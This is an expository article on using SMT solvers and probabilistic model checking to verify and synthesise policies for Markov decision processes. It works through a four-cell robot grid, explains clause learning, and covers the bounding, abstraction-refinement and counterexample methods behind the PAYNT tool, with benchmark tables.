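# Verifying and synthesising reinforcement-learning policies with SMT solvers

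## Sequential decision models, policies and SMT solvers

A policy is a rule that picks an action from what an agent sees. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees follows a policy, and so does a neural network that steers a drone. Reinforcement learning produces policies by trial and error, and engineers usually judge the result by running it many times. Test runs don't show what the policy does in situations that never came up, but SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers can sometimes determine this by calculation. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers or other structured objects has a solution. Given the right formula, it can check an existing policy, search for one that meets a requirement, or prove that no such policy exists.

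This work combines two older fields, taking its models of an agent whose actions have random outcomes from planning research and its solvers from automated reasoning. An example with four cells is enough to introduce the models.

### A robot on four cells

A robot moves on a grid with two rows and two columns. It starts in the south-west cell and should reach the goal in the north-east cell. The south-east cell is a pit, and the north-west cell is ordinary floor. In every step the robot drives either north or east. The move works with probability 0.8. With probability 0.1 the wheels spin and the robot stays put, and with probability 0.1 it skids into the pit. If it drives against the outer wall, it stays put with probability 0.9 and skids into the pit with probability 0.1. The run ends when the robot reaches the goal or the pit.

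This is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the tool SMPMC, defines an MDP by a finite set of states (here the cells), an initial state, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward for each state. For each state and each action available there, the transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the robot got there. In the grid, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and nothing else gives a reward.

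The simplest kind of policy assigns one action to every state. The robot has a choice in two cells, with two actions in each, so there are four such policies. Each policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, where the next state depends only on the current state and chance. The value of a policy is the expected total reward in its Markov chain, which here equals the probability of reaching the goal.

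One policy drives north from the start and east from the north-west cell. From the north-west cell the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and gets another try with probability 0.1, so the value v of that cell satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.1v, which gives 8/9. The value w of the start cell satisfies w = 0.8 · 8/9 + 0.1w, which gives 64/81, or about 0.790. The other three policies have value 0 because they either steer the robot from the start towards the pit or push it against the north wall until it skids. Probabilistic model checking computes such values, or bounds on them, and compares them with a threshold. For example, the north-then-east policy meets the requirement that the value be at least 0.7.

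### Why the best unrestricted policy is easy to find

Listing every policy works for four of them. With two actions in each of 20 cells there are already more than a million. Finding the best one is nevertheless easy, and value iteration, the standard method, never looks at whole policies at all. It starts with a crude guess for every state, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and then sweeps over the states again and again. In each sweep every state other than the goal and the pit gets a new value:

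new v(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. For each action, the method averages the values of the next states, weighted by these probabilities, and keeps the highest average. After k sweeps, v(s) is the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal within k steps. The table shows five sweeps on the grid, once from the guess 0 and once from the guess 1.

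| Sweep | North-west cell, from 0 | Start cell, from 0 | North-west cell, from 1 | Start cell, from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.888 | 0.768 | 0.889 | 0.793 |
| 4 | 0.8888 | 0.7872 | 0.8889 | 0.7905 |
| 5 | 0.88888 | 0.78976 | 0.88889 | 0.79017 |

Starting from 0, the numbers climb towards the true values and never pass them. Tools have commonly stopped when a sweep changes the values by less than some tolerance, but this rule does not bound the remaining error. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) gives a five-state MDP in which the rule, with a tolerance of 0.05, stops at 0.42 although the true value is 0.5. A second run that starts above the true values supplies the missing bound, because the true values must lie between the two runs. On the grid, five sweeps place the start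 cell's value between 0.78976 and 0.79017. Where a policy can circle forever among a few states, the run from above can stay at its initial guess of 1 however many sweeps are made, so tools that use this method first merge such loops into single states. Hartmanns and Kaminski avoid this merging by running ordinary value iteration, guessing an upper bound slightly above the result, and sweeping again from that guess. If every value falls, the guess was a true upper bound.

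The procedure works because raising the value of one state never lowers the value of the states that lead to it, so choosing the best action in each state separately gives the best policy overall. Linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, solves an MDP exactly in polynomial time. However, it often performs worse than other approaches beyond a few thousand states, according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024). PRISM and Storm, the two best-known probabilistic model checkers, use variants of value iteration by default. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on Storm, models a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The model has about 22,500 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.6314.

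### When states must share an action

Suppose the robot's only sensor reads the colour of the floor, and both cells in which it has a choice are grey. The model is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which is an MDP with a function that assigns an observation to each state. The policy must act on observations, so two states that look alike get the same action.

If a policy must always take the same action on grey floor, it can only be "always north" or "always east", and both have value 0. A randomised policy that drives north with probability 3/4 and east with probability 1/4 at every step reaches the goal with probability 4/9, and no other fixed mixture does better.

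Memory helps more. A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed, finite number of memory states. At each step it maps an observation and its current memory state to an action and a new memory state. *My Brain is Full* (2013) calls this a "free finite memory policy" and uses "finite-state controller" for machines in which each memory state stands for one fixed action. With two memory states, the robot can drive north in state 1 and then switch to state 2, where it always drives east. Its first move takes it to the north-west cell with probability 0.8, and from there it succeeds with probability 8/9, so the value is 32/45, about 0.711. This is below the 0.790 achieved with full sight because the robot cannot notice when its wheels spin in the first step, and it then drives east from the start cell into the pit. More memory does not improve the value on this grid. A threshold of 0.7 can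 therefore be met with full sight, or with grey floor and two memory states, but not with grey floor and a single memory state.

In Volk and colleagues' version of the board game, somebody steals fruit before the game begins. Not seeing the trees lowers the probability of winning only slightly, from 0.66574 for a policy that sees them to 0.65986 for the best policy that does not, but the second figure took significantly longer to compute.

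The problem is difficult because states that must share an action can need different ones. East is right in the north-west cell and fatal at the start, so choosing the best action separately for each cell produces a policy the robot cannot follow. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, show how such a restriction makes the optimisation problem nonlinear. The linear program for an unrestricted MDP has one unknown x(s, a) for each state and action, which measures how much of the time the agent spends in state s taking action a. If the agent must use the same action probabilities π(a) in every state, x(s, a) becomes the product of two unknowns, x(s) · π(a), and the program is no longer linear. They prove that even this restricted problem is NP-hard.

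Their survey of related cases shows that the difficulty of finding the best policy depends heavily on the kind of controller. Finding the best deterministic policy without memory is NP-complete in a POMDP. Checking a proposed policy only requires solving a system of linear equations, but every known method for finding the best one takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem is also NP-complete for deterministic controllers with a fixed number of memory states. With no limit on memory it is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

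States may also have to share an action even when sensors can tell them apart. An engineer may want a policy that fits into a small decision tree so that a person can read it, and a tree with few branches must treat many states alike. In the running example of Heck and colleagues, a beetle crossing a tiled floor must move in the same direction on all tiles of one colour, and in different directions on blue and yellow tiles. Coloured MDPs record such links between choices in a single model.

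The number of candidate policies grows quickly even when each choice has few options. In *An Oracle-Guided Approach to Constrained Policy Synthesis Under Uncertainty*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) count the policies for a protocol in which identical stations on a ring toss biased coins until they agree on which of them holds a token. With nine possible biases and no memory, there are nine policies. Adding one bit of memory per station raises this to 648, and letting the stations also use the token bits raises it to 10,368. An improved variant has more than 3 million. Model checking any one of these policies is straightforward, but checking all of them individually is impractical.

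### Learning, checking and finding a policy

A reinforcement-learning algorithm would learn a policy for the grid without being given the numbers 0.8 and 0.1. It lets the robot drive, records which actions led to high rewards, and makes the policy choose them more often. In large problems the policy is often a neural network, because a table could not list every situation. The resulting policy may be excellent, but the algorithm does not prove anything about it.

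Verification means checking whether a finished policy meets a requirement. The calculation that gave 64/81 verified the north-then-east policy against the threshold of 0.7. A policy being verified can come from a person, a planner or a training run.

Synthesis starts from the requirement alone. The designer fixes a policy format, such as "one action per floor colour" or "two memory states", and the solver either fills in the open choices to meet the requirement or proves that this is impossible. Only synthesis can show that a format is not expressive enough for the task, because when training produces a bad policy, either the format or the training could be at fault.

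Reinforcement learning can work without a model with known probabilities, but verification and synthesis both need one when they deal with values or probabilities. The results of verification and synthesis then apply to that model.

### SAT solvers and clause learning

Every open choice in a policy is a discrete decision, and computer scientists have spent decades developing programs that search through combinations of such decisions. The basic problem, SAT, is to determine whether a formula built from yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not" has an assignment that makes it true. Solvers work on a list of clauses, each a set of alternatives joined by "or", and a solution must satisfy at least one alternative in every clause.

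With n Boolean variables there are 2ⁿ assignments. Modern solvers avoid trying most of them by using conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Monniaux, 2016) describes in detail. The solver builds up a partial assignment. Whenever all but one of a clause's alternatives are false, it sets the remaining one to true. When nothing more follows in this way, it picks an unassigned variable and tries a value. If every alternative in a clause becomes false, the solver traces which earlier settings caused the failure and adds a new clause that forbids that combination. It then undoes the choices that led to the failure and continues.

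A formula might contain the clauses "not a, or b" and "not a, or not b", perhaps among a thousand others. If the solver tries a = true, the first clause forces b to be true, which makes the second clause false. The solver traces this conflict back to a = true alone and learns the clause "not a", which rules out every assignment with a = true, half of the total.

For certain families of formulas, every proof that clause learning can produce is exponentially long. The best-known family encodes the attempt to put n + 1 pigeons into n holes, one to a hole.

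### Adding arithmetic

SAT formulas contain no numbers, but an SMT solver accepts formulas built from comparisons such as x + y ≤ 2. Its CDCL solver treats each comparison as a yes-or-no variable and searches for a combination of values that satisfies the clauses. Its theory solver, a procedure specialised for one domain such as linear arithmetic, then checks whether the comparisons in that combination can hold together. If they cannot, it returns a conflict, which is a set of comparisons that cannot all be true. The CDCL solver turns the conflict into a clause and continues searching. *SMT(LIA) Sampling with High Diversity* (2025) notes that most current SMT solvers, including Z3 and cvc5, handle linear integer arithmetic this way.

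In a small example of the loop, the constraints are that the numbers x and y are non-negative, x + y is at most 2, and x is at least 3 or y is at least 3.

1. The solver gives each comparison a name: A for x ≥ 0, B for y ≥ 0, C for x + y ≤ 2, D for x ≥ 3 and E for y ≥ 3. The formula becomes "A and B and C and (D or E)".
2. A, B and C each form a clause of their own, so they must be true. The arithmetic solver has no objection, since x = 0 and y = 0 satisfy all three.
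3. Nothing forces D or E yet. The search picks D. Now y ≥ 0 and x ≥ 3 add up to x + y ≥ 3, which contradicts x + y ≤ 2, and the arithmetic solver returns the conflict {B, C, D}.
4. The CDCL solver learns the clause "not B, or not C, or not D" and withdraws its choice. B and C are true, so D must be false.
5. With D false, the clause "D or E" forces E to be true. Now x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 3 add up to x + y ≥ 3, and the conflict is {A, C, E}.
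6. The clause learned from this conflict, "not A, or not C, or not E", has no alternative left that could be true, and the search has no earlier choice to withdraw. The answer is "unsatisfiable".

If the limit on x + y had been 4, step 3 would have succeeded, and the solver would have returned "satisfiable" with a solution such as x = 3, y = 0.

The conflict in step 3 did not involve A, and the one in step 5 did not involve B. Short conflicts like these make the method fast. If the formula contained twenty more yes-or-no choices unrelated to x and y, the three-part clause from step 3 would rule out D for all of their million or so combinations. For linear arithmetic, the theory solver usually runs a version of the simplex algorithm, which gives a multiplier for each comparison in a conflict. Multiplying each comparison by its multiplier and adding the results gives a plainly false inequality,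 so anyone can check the conflict without trusting the solver. In step 3, all the multipliers are 1 and the sum is 0 ≥ 1.

Real SMT solvers also call the theory solver before the assignment is complete and use the consequences it derives. A good arithmetic solver could derive from A, B and C that x and y are at most 2, so D and E are both false and the SMT solver would not need to guess.

The division of labour has a weakness that matters for policies. Monniaux describes a chain of n stages, each with two possible routes. One route takes at most 2 time units and then at most 3, and the other takes at most 3 and then at most 2. Each stage therefore takes at most 5 time units, and the whole chain at most 5n. To prove this, a solver of the kind just described still has to refute all 2ⁿ combinations of routes one by one, more than a billion for 30 stages. Its clauses can only combine comparisons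 that occur in the formula, and "this stage takes at most 5" does not occur. Adding such bounds makes the formula far easier to solve. A search through policies also needs bounds that cover many combinations at once.

Even so, solvers have improved a great deal. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a set of lecture slides by Barrett (2026), describes 3,100 benchmark problems on bit-vectors (the fixed-width numbers inside computers) that no solver had solved by 2010. Solvers can now solve all but 200 of them, including more than 2,000 in under a second each.

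### A policy question as a formula

The robot on grey floor can be encoded in the same way. A yes-or-no variable N stands for "drive north on grey", and the real variables s and c are the values of the start cell and the north-west cell. If N is true, then s = 0.8c + 0.1s and c = 0.9c. If N is false, then s = 0.1s and c = 0.8 + 0.1c. The requirement is s ≥ 0.7.

The solver first tries N = true, but the equations then give c = 0 and hence s = 0, which conflicts with the requirement. N must therefore be false, which also gives s = 0, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". With full observability, each cell would have its own variable. The solver could then choose north at the start and east in the north-west cell, find s = 64/81, and return "satisfiable".

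Heck and colleagues use formulas of this kind only as a baseline. SMPMC replaces the arithmetic with a theory solver that runs a probabilistic model checker. Neural networks also fit the scheme, at least those built from the function max(0, x), because each unit is a choice between two linear rules.

### What "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" mean

An SMT solver searches for a solution to a formula. In synthesis the formula describes a good policy, but in verification it usually describes a violation, so the hope is that no solution exists. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) explains for beginners this standard method of proving a claim by asserting its opposite and checking that the solver finds no solution.

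| Question | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| Does a good policy exist? | Yes, and the solution is such a policy | No policy in the given format is good |
| Does a violation exist? | Yes, and the solution is a case in which the policy fails | The policy has the property everywhere in the model |

To find a violation on the grid, one might ask whether the policy moves towards the pit from any cell. For "always east" the formula is satisfiable, and the solution is the start cell. For the north-then-east policy it is unsatisfiable. In synthesis, "unsatisfiable" means only that no policy of the chosen format meets the specification. With a threshold of 0.7, the formula was unsatisfiable for one memory state, but it becomes satisfiable when a second is added.

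A method is sound if it never gives a wrong verdict, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Neither property is much use alone, since a method that never gives a verdict is still sound.

In value iteration, soundness can depend on the direction of the claim. The run from 0 yields lower bounds. After three sweeps, its bound for the start cell is 0.768, which proves that some policy with full sight achieves 0.7, but it cannot prove that no policy achieves 0.8, however long it runs. The run from 1 yields upper bounds and proves this after three sweeps, when its bound is 0.793. A tool that stops the run from 0 by the usual rule and reports the result as the value is not sound, although the error stays within the tolerance on most models people have studied. SMT solvers compute with exact fractions, and Barrett and colleagues point out that this makes them slower than floating-point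 tools on problems that are mostly arithmetic.

Completeness depends on the domain. For Boolean combinations of linear constraints over the real numbers, SMT solvers are both sound and complete, though sometimes very slow. For polynomial constraints over the integers, no method can be both, and the solver may return "unknown". It may also do so when a formula contains a universal quantifier, or when time or memory runs out. Similarly, no method can be both sound and complete for POMDPs when the controller's memory is unlimited. Searching controllers with one memory state, then two, and so on will find a good controller if one with finite memory exists, but otherwise the search may never stop.

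A solution is also easier to check than an answer of "unsatisfiable". To check a solution, a reader can put the policy into the model, solve the equations for the resulting Markov chain, and compare the value with the threshold. "Unsatisfiable" is a claim about every candidate, so evaluating a single policy cannot confirm it. Monniaux warns that a highly optimised solver is likely to contain bugs, so it is useful to have a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check line by line. Some solvers, including cvc5, produce such proofs on request.

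## Bounding many policies with one calculation

Finding the best policy is hard when some states must share an action, but easy when every state may choose its own. If the best policy without the sharing rule reaches the goal with probability 0.75, no policy that obeys the rule can do better. One run of a model checker can therefore rule out millions of candidates when the required probability is higher than 0.75.

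### Coloured MDPs

To apply this idea to many kinds of controller, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe all candidates in a single model, called a coloured MDP. Each open choice is a parameter with a finite set of possible values, and there are finitely many parameters. A full assignment gives every parameter a value and describes one candidate. The coloured MDP combines an MDP with a colouring, which labels each action in each state with the parameter values it requires. A label can involve one parameter, several or none. For every full assignment, exactly one action in each state must have a label that agrees with it, so the assignment turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

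The robot on grey floor has one parameter, its direction on grey, which labels the actions in both cells. If the robot has two memory states, each state of the model is a pair of a cell and a memory state. There is then one parameter for "grey, memory state 1" and one for "grey, memory state 2", and each parameter's value is an action plus the next memory state. Each parameter has four possible values, which makes 16 controllers. Two robots that cannot communicate have separate parameters, and each joint action has labels from both. Parameters can also stand for gaps in a program, such as the capacity of a queue. Controllers with unlimited memory cannot be represented this way, because there are infinitely many of them.

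A partial assignment leaves some parameters without values. Its induced MDP keeps every action whose label does not contradict the assignment, so each state still has at least one action. Heck and colleagues label actions with sets of full assignments instead, which lets them exclude combinations of values with a logical formula.

An ordinary policy for a coloured MDP picks an action in each state separately, and the labels of these actions may give the same parameter different values. The policy is consistent if this never happens. Every full assignment yields a consistent policy, and every consistent policy comes from at least one full assignment. Two assignments yield the same policy if they differ only in parameters that do not appear in the labels of the chosen actions.

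### The bound and its proof

For any coloured MDP, the theorem of Andriushchenko and colleagues puts four numbers in order:

minimum over all policies ≤ minimum over consistent policies ≤ maximum over consistent policies ≤ maximum over all policies

The theorem holds because the consistent policies are a subset of all policies, and adding members to a set cannot lower its maximum or raise its minimum. The minimum and maximum over all policies are the two values that a model checker computes easily. The theorem also applies to the MDP induced by a partial assignment, where it bounds every candidate that completes the assignment.

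In a small example, the start state leads to states s1 and s2 with probability 1/2 each, and a policy must choose the same action in both. Action 0 reaches the goal with probability 0.9 from s1 and 0.1 from s2. Action 1 reaches it with probability 0.2 from s1 and 0.6 from s2.

| Action in s1 | Action in s2 | Consistent? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4 |
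| 0 | 1 | no | (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | no | (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15 |

The two candidates have values 0.5 and 0.4, and the bounds are 0.15 and 0.75. If the requirement is a value of at least 0.8, one call to the model checker shows that no candidate meets it, since even the inconsistent policies stay below 0.8. If the requirement is at least 0.1, one call proves that every candidate meets it. No candidate reaches 0.6 either, but the upper bound of 0.75 is too high to prove this.

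On grey floor, dropping the link between the two cells restores full observability. The upper bound is then 64/81, about 0.790, for controllers with any number of memory states, although none of them exceeds 0.711. The bound rules out a threshold of 0.8 for all these controllers at once, but it is too loose to rule out 0.75, which none of them reaches either.

The theorem is about exact maxima and minima, so a safe refutation needs an upper bound on the maximum. A run of value iteration from 0 does not give one.

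### Splitting the candidates

When the bound is too loose, abstraction refinement splits the candidates into smaller sets and bounds each set separately. *Shepherding Hordes of Markov Chains* (Češka, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach for sets of Markov chains. Earlier tools either checked the chains one by one or built a single large MDP that chose a candidate in its first step and recorded that choice in every later state, so the model grew with the number of candidates. The 2019 method leaves out this record, which keeps the model small. In a pole-balancing problem with 1.3 million candidates, each candidate had 5,689 states on average, and the abstraction covering all of them had 6,793.

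For a requirement that the value be at least ν, the procedure takes a set of candidates and computes its bounds.

1. If the upper bound is below ν, it discards the whole set.
2. If the lower bound is at least ν, every candidate in the set is a solution.
3. If the policy that attains the upper bound is consistent and its value is at least ν, that policy is a solution.
4. Otherwise it splits the set in two and repeats the procedure on each part.

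The procedure splits on a parameter to which the maximising policy gives inconsistent values. In the example with ν = 0.6, that policy uses action 0 in s1 and action 1 in s2, so it gives the shared parameter two values. The procedure puts value 0 in one part and value 1 in the other, which excludes the inconsistent policy from both. Each part is then a single Markov chain. The two chains have values 0.5 and 0.4, both below ν, so the procedure discards them.

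That took three calls for two candidates, one more than checking them individually. In the worst case, abstraction refinement needs about twice as many calls as there are candidates, and it saves time only when it can discard large sets of them early. The choice of which parameter to split first therefore matters.

Andriushchenko and colleagues give each inconsistent parameter a score. For every state s and action a, they average the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, using the values from the model-checking call just made. The difference d(s, h) is the highest such average minus the lowest, taken over the actions in s that belong to the conflicting values of parameter h. The score is

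score(h) = Σ visits(s) · d(s, h)

where the sum runs over all states and visits(s) is the expected number of visits to s under the inconsistent policy. In the example, the difference is 0.7 in s1 and 0.5 in s2, and each state gets half a visit on average, so the score is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6. A parameter whose actions differ by 0.9, but only in a state that one run in twenty visits, would score 0.045. The procedure splits the parameter with the highest score, because settling it is likely to tighten the bound most.

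The 2019 version instead counted how often the best and the worst policy used each value. On a maze problem with 9.4 million candidates, the new score and other optimisations cut the running time from 3,028 seconds to less than one.

The same loop can find the best candidate by starting with a low threshold and raising the threshold each time it finds a better candidate. It does not need to recheck the sets it has discarded, because they could not meet even a lower threshold.

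### Learning from one bad candidate

Counterexample generalisation works in the opposite direction, from a single candidate to a set. *Model Repair Revamped*, an overview by Češka, Dehnert and colleagues (2021), compares the two approaches. An early version for Markov chains appeared in *Counterexample-Driven Synthesis for Probabilistic Program Sketches* (2019). An SMT solver proposes a parameter assignment not yet excluded, and a model checker evaluates the resulting Markov chain. If the chain violates the requirement, the method looks for a part of it that is enough to cause the violation regardless of the rest. The parameters that govern this part form the conflict. Every assignment with the same values for those parameters also violates the requirement, so the solver learns a clause that excludes them all.

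One test problem is a power manager for a device that serves requests from a queue. If the first candidate's queue has room for only one request, it may lose too many requests even when the device always runs at full power. The conflict then contains only the queue capacity, so the solver discards every candidate with capacity 1.

Large conflicts are much less useful, because they exclude few candidates besides the one already checked. *Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2021) shows how bounds can shrink conflicts. In its example, parameter X sends a run from the start to s1 or s2, and the probability of failure must be at most 0.3. From s1 the run fails with probability 0.6 and ends safely with probability 0.2. Parameter Y decides whether it fails in the remaining 0.2 of cases. From s2 the run fails with probability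 0.2 and ends safely with probability 0.6, and Y again decides the remaining 0.2. The four candidates fail with probability 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so only the last is acceptable.

Suppose the solver first proposes the candidate with 0.8, which goes to s1. The faulty part of the chain includes s1, whose behaviour depends on Y, so the conflict is {X, Y} and excludes only this candidate. However, the abstraction shows that every candidate fails from s1 with probability at least 0.6. This bound alone exceeds 0.3, so the analysis does not need to consider how s1 behaves. The conflict shrinks to {X}, and the solver discards both candidates that go to s1.

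This argument needs lower bounds when the limit is on failure, and the 2021 paper uses them. The definition printed in the 2025 article uses upper bounds instead, which would be unsound if taken literally. In the example, the upper bound at the start is 0.8, which exceeds 0.3 before any parameter is fixed, so the method would discard all four candidates, including the good one.

Finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete, so the method computes a reasonably small one instead. It starts with an empty conflict and adds the parameters of one reachable state at a time until the part of the chain they govern violates the requirement. This takes at most as many model-checking calls as there are parameters. On one version of the power-management problem in the 2021 tests, computing a counterexample this way took about 0.007 seconds, compared with 0.45 seconds for an earlier method that minimised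 a different measure of size.

A hybrid method alternates between abstraction refinement, which supplies bounds for a set of candidates, and counterexample generalisation, which uses those bounds within that set. It gives more time to whichever approach discards more assignments per second.

### When each approach is cheap

The threshold has the largest influence on how long abstraction refinement takes. In 2019, Češka and colleagues sorted about a million maze controllers by whether their expected number of steps to the goal was below a threshold. The best controller needed 9.8 steps on average. Sorting took 189 rounds and 5 seconds with a threshold of 10, but 55,875 rounds and 608 seconds with a threshold of 30.

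To explain this, they consider parameters with two values each, so that the candidates are the corners of a cube with one dimension per parameter. When all parameters matter about equally, a candidate's value depends on how many of them differ from the best corner, so the boundary between good and bad candidates runs diagonally through the cube. The procedure can only cut parallel to the faces, so it needs few cuts when the boundary is close to the best corner and a great many when the boundary passes through the middle. Engineers usually want a candidate close to the best, which is the case that needs few cuts.

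Abstraction refinement works poorly when the best action for a shared parameter varies a lot from state to state. One example is Herman's protocol, a ring of coin-tossing stations. Without the links, each station would use a different coin, which helps the ring settle quickly. The maximising policies are therefore inconsistent almost everywhere and are little help in deciding where to split. In the 2019 tests, with only 576 candidates, abstraction refinement took 333 seconds at one threshold, while checking the candidates one by one took 55 seconds. The abstraction was also about four times the size of an average candidate.

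Counterexample generalisation avoids building this large model, and each of its rounds needs little computation. It works well if a few parameters are enough to cause a violation. If the fault depends on most of the parameters, each conflict excludes only a few candidates and the search is little better than enumeration. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw both behaviours within single runs, where small conflicts removed much of the search space at first, but the method then found no more small conflicts in what was left.

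The hybrid can solve in minutes problems that take either approach alone more than a day. In the 2021 tests, the task was to prove that none of 3.1 million variants of Herman's protocol settled faster than a given limit. One-by-one checking took more than 27 hours and abstraction refinement took 47 hours. The hybrid took 13.4 minutes, using only two rounds of abstraction refinement and 14,280 rounds of counterexamples. Even the loose early bounds made the conflicts small enough for the search to finish quickly.

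SMPMC applies the same upper bound to the solver's partial assignments and avoids generalising from single policies, a step that Heck and colleagues say often requires a lot of computation.

### What PAYNT can solve

The tool PAYNT implements both approaches and the hybrid. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on one processor core, with a 30-minute limit when comparing the methods. The table shows some of the results.

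| Problem | Candidates | Hybrid | Abstraction refinement | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herman's protocol | 3.1 million | 18 s | 61 s | over 30 min |
| Power management, one queue | 16,000 | 138 s | 110 s | 757 s |
| Grid | 65,000 | 3 s | 12 s | 1 s |
| Grid, four memory states | 65,000 | 22 s | 64 s | 22 s |
| Maze, three memory states | 7.9 · 10²⁵ | 38 s | 37 s | over 30 min |
| Refuelling, two memory states | 1.1 · 10⁴¹ | under 1 s | 104 s | over 30 min |

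The number of candidates does not predict the running time well. The refuelling problem has by far the most candidates, yet the hybrid solved it with 61 rounds of abstraction refinement and two of counterexamples. Abstraction refinement alone needed 76,000 rounds. The hybrid was sometimes slower than the better of the other two approaches, but never by much, so it is a sensible default when the best approach is not known in advance.

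On Herman's protocol, the hybrid handled more than three million candidates with 11 rounds of abstraction refinement and 709 rounds of counterexamples. This version of the model has a larger abstraction than the 2021 version, so the 18 seconds can't be compared directly with the earlier 13.4 minutes.

In the power-management problem, the controller must use as little power as possible while losing at most one request on average. It distinguishes only four levels of queue occupancy. The designers left open two of the boundaries between levels, the power mode at each level (sleep, idle or active) and the queue capacity, which gives 5 · 4 · 3⁴ · 10 = 16,200 candidates. The best one has room for six requests, is idle at the lowest level and active at the others, and loses 0.617 requests on average. Staying active all the time with the largest queue would use about 7% more power.

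A larger version with two queues, for urgent and ordinary requests, has over 43 million candidates. PAYNT found the best one in about 6.5 hours, whereas checking them individually would have taken over a month. The best candidate uses 30% less power than an always-active controller. When the researchers accepted any result within 0.2% of the best, a difference that would hardly matter to an engineer, the search took seven minutes.

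In the grid-meeting problem, two agents on an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles try to meet as soon as possible. They cannot communicate, and each sees only the obstacles next to it. PAYNT proved within a second that no pair of controllers without memory guarantees a meeting. With two memory states each, there are 10¹⁸ pairs, and PAYNT found the best in 15 seconds. The search took 10 minutes when moves failed with probability 0.1. The hardest version also limited one agent to seeing obstacles to its east and the other to seeing obstacles to its west. The search then took 17 minutes, and the best pair needed 9.77 steps on average, compared with 6.76 for agents that could see all adjacent obstacles.

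Adding memory to the controller eventually makes the search too large to finish. In a maze with limits on how often the agent visits certain cells, PAYNT found the best controller with three memory states in 42 seconds and took two and a half minutes in total to prove that none of the 4.1 · 10¹¹ candidates was better. With four memory states, it found a slightly better controller after about nine minutes, raising the probability of success from 0.943 to 0.946. After half an hour, it had covered 8% of the 1.8 · 10¹⁶ candidates. The controller it found is known to meet the requirements, but a better one with four memory states may exist.

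Comparisons with InfJESP, a planner that improves each agent's controller in turn, show the same pattern. On a box-pushing task, PAYNT reached a value of 224.7 in 46 seconds with two memory states per agent. InfJESP reached 219.2 in 654 seconds with 85 states for one agent and 89 for the other, although the sizes of the two kinds of controller are not directly comparable. On DecTiger, where two agents must work out which door hides a tiger, InfJESP reached 8.22 and PAYNT only −2.28. A good controller for DecTiger needs a lot of memory, and the abstraction takes a lot of computation because nearly every action can lead to every state.

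### Conditional probabilities

Some requirements concern only some of the runs. For example, an airport monitor might have to keep the probability of a collision low given the sensor readings so far. *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (Češka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) extends abstraction refinement to such requirements. The conditional probability of reaching a goal G given evidence E is the probability of reaching both, divided by the probability of reaching E.

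A model checker cannot maximise the two parts of this fraction separately. Suppose policy A reaches both the target and the evidence with probability 0.3, and reaches the evidence with probability 0.6. For policy B, these probabilities are 0.09 and 0.1. The conditional probability is 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, but dividing the largest numerator by the largest denominator gives 0.5. The older restart method changes the model so that runs which can no longer reach the evidence go back to the start. This is correct, but it adds many loops, which make value iteration converge slowly.

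The new method asks whether any policy reaches a given threshold λ. Among policies with a positive probability of reaching the evidence, it maximises

Pr(G and E) − λ · Pr(E)

and checks whether the result is at least 0. With λ = 0.8, policy A scores 0.3 − 0.48 = −0.18 and policy B scores 0.09 − 0.08 = 0.01, so the answer is yes. The expression is an expected total reward, which model checkers handle well, and the method adds no loops to the model.

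The bounding theorem also holds for conditional queries, since consistent policies are still a subset of all policies. In one of the paper's examples, the threshold is 0.6 and the first upper bound is 2/3, from a policy that treats two linked states differently. After the set of policies is split in two, no policy in one part reaches the evidence and the upper bound in the other is 5/9, so no consistent policy meets the threshold. A conditional query yields a value only for the initial state, so the procedure cannot use the score based on expected visits to choose where to split. It instead splits at the inconsistent state farthest from the start.

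Češka and colleagues added both methods to PAYNT and compared them under a 15-minute time limit, first using floating-point numbers and then exact fractions.

| Problem | Consistent policies | New method | Restart | New method, exact | Restart, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar cipher | 10⁸ | 29 s | over 15 min | 66 s | 86 s |
| Airport monitor | 1.8 · 10¹⁴ | 21 s | over 15 min | 39 s | 361 s |
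| Power management | 1,620 | 4 s | over 15 min | 9 s | 14 s |
| Virus | 12,000 | 2 s | 5 s | 12 s | 10 s |
| Ladder network | 8.6 · 10¹¹ | over 15 min | over 15 min | over 15 min | over 15 min |

On the cipher, the new method completed about 1,500 rounds per second in floating point, and the restart method completed fewer than one. The models are small, with at most about 2,000 states, so the speed of each call determines how many sets of policies the procedure can examine. Checking only whether a threshold is reachable also saves time. On the power-management problem, the procedure took 4 seconds this way and 46 seconds when it computed the best conditional probability in every round.

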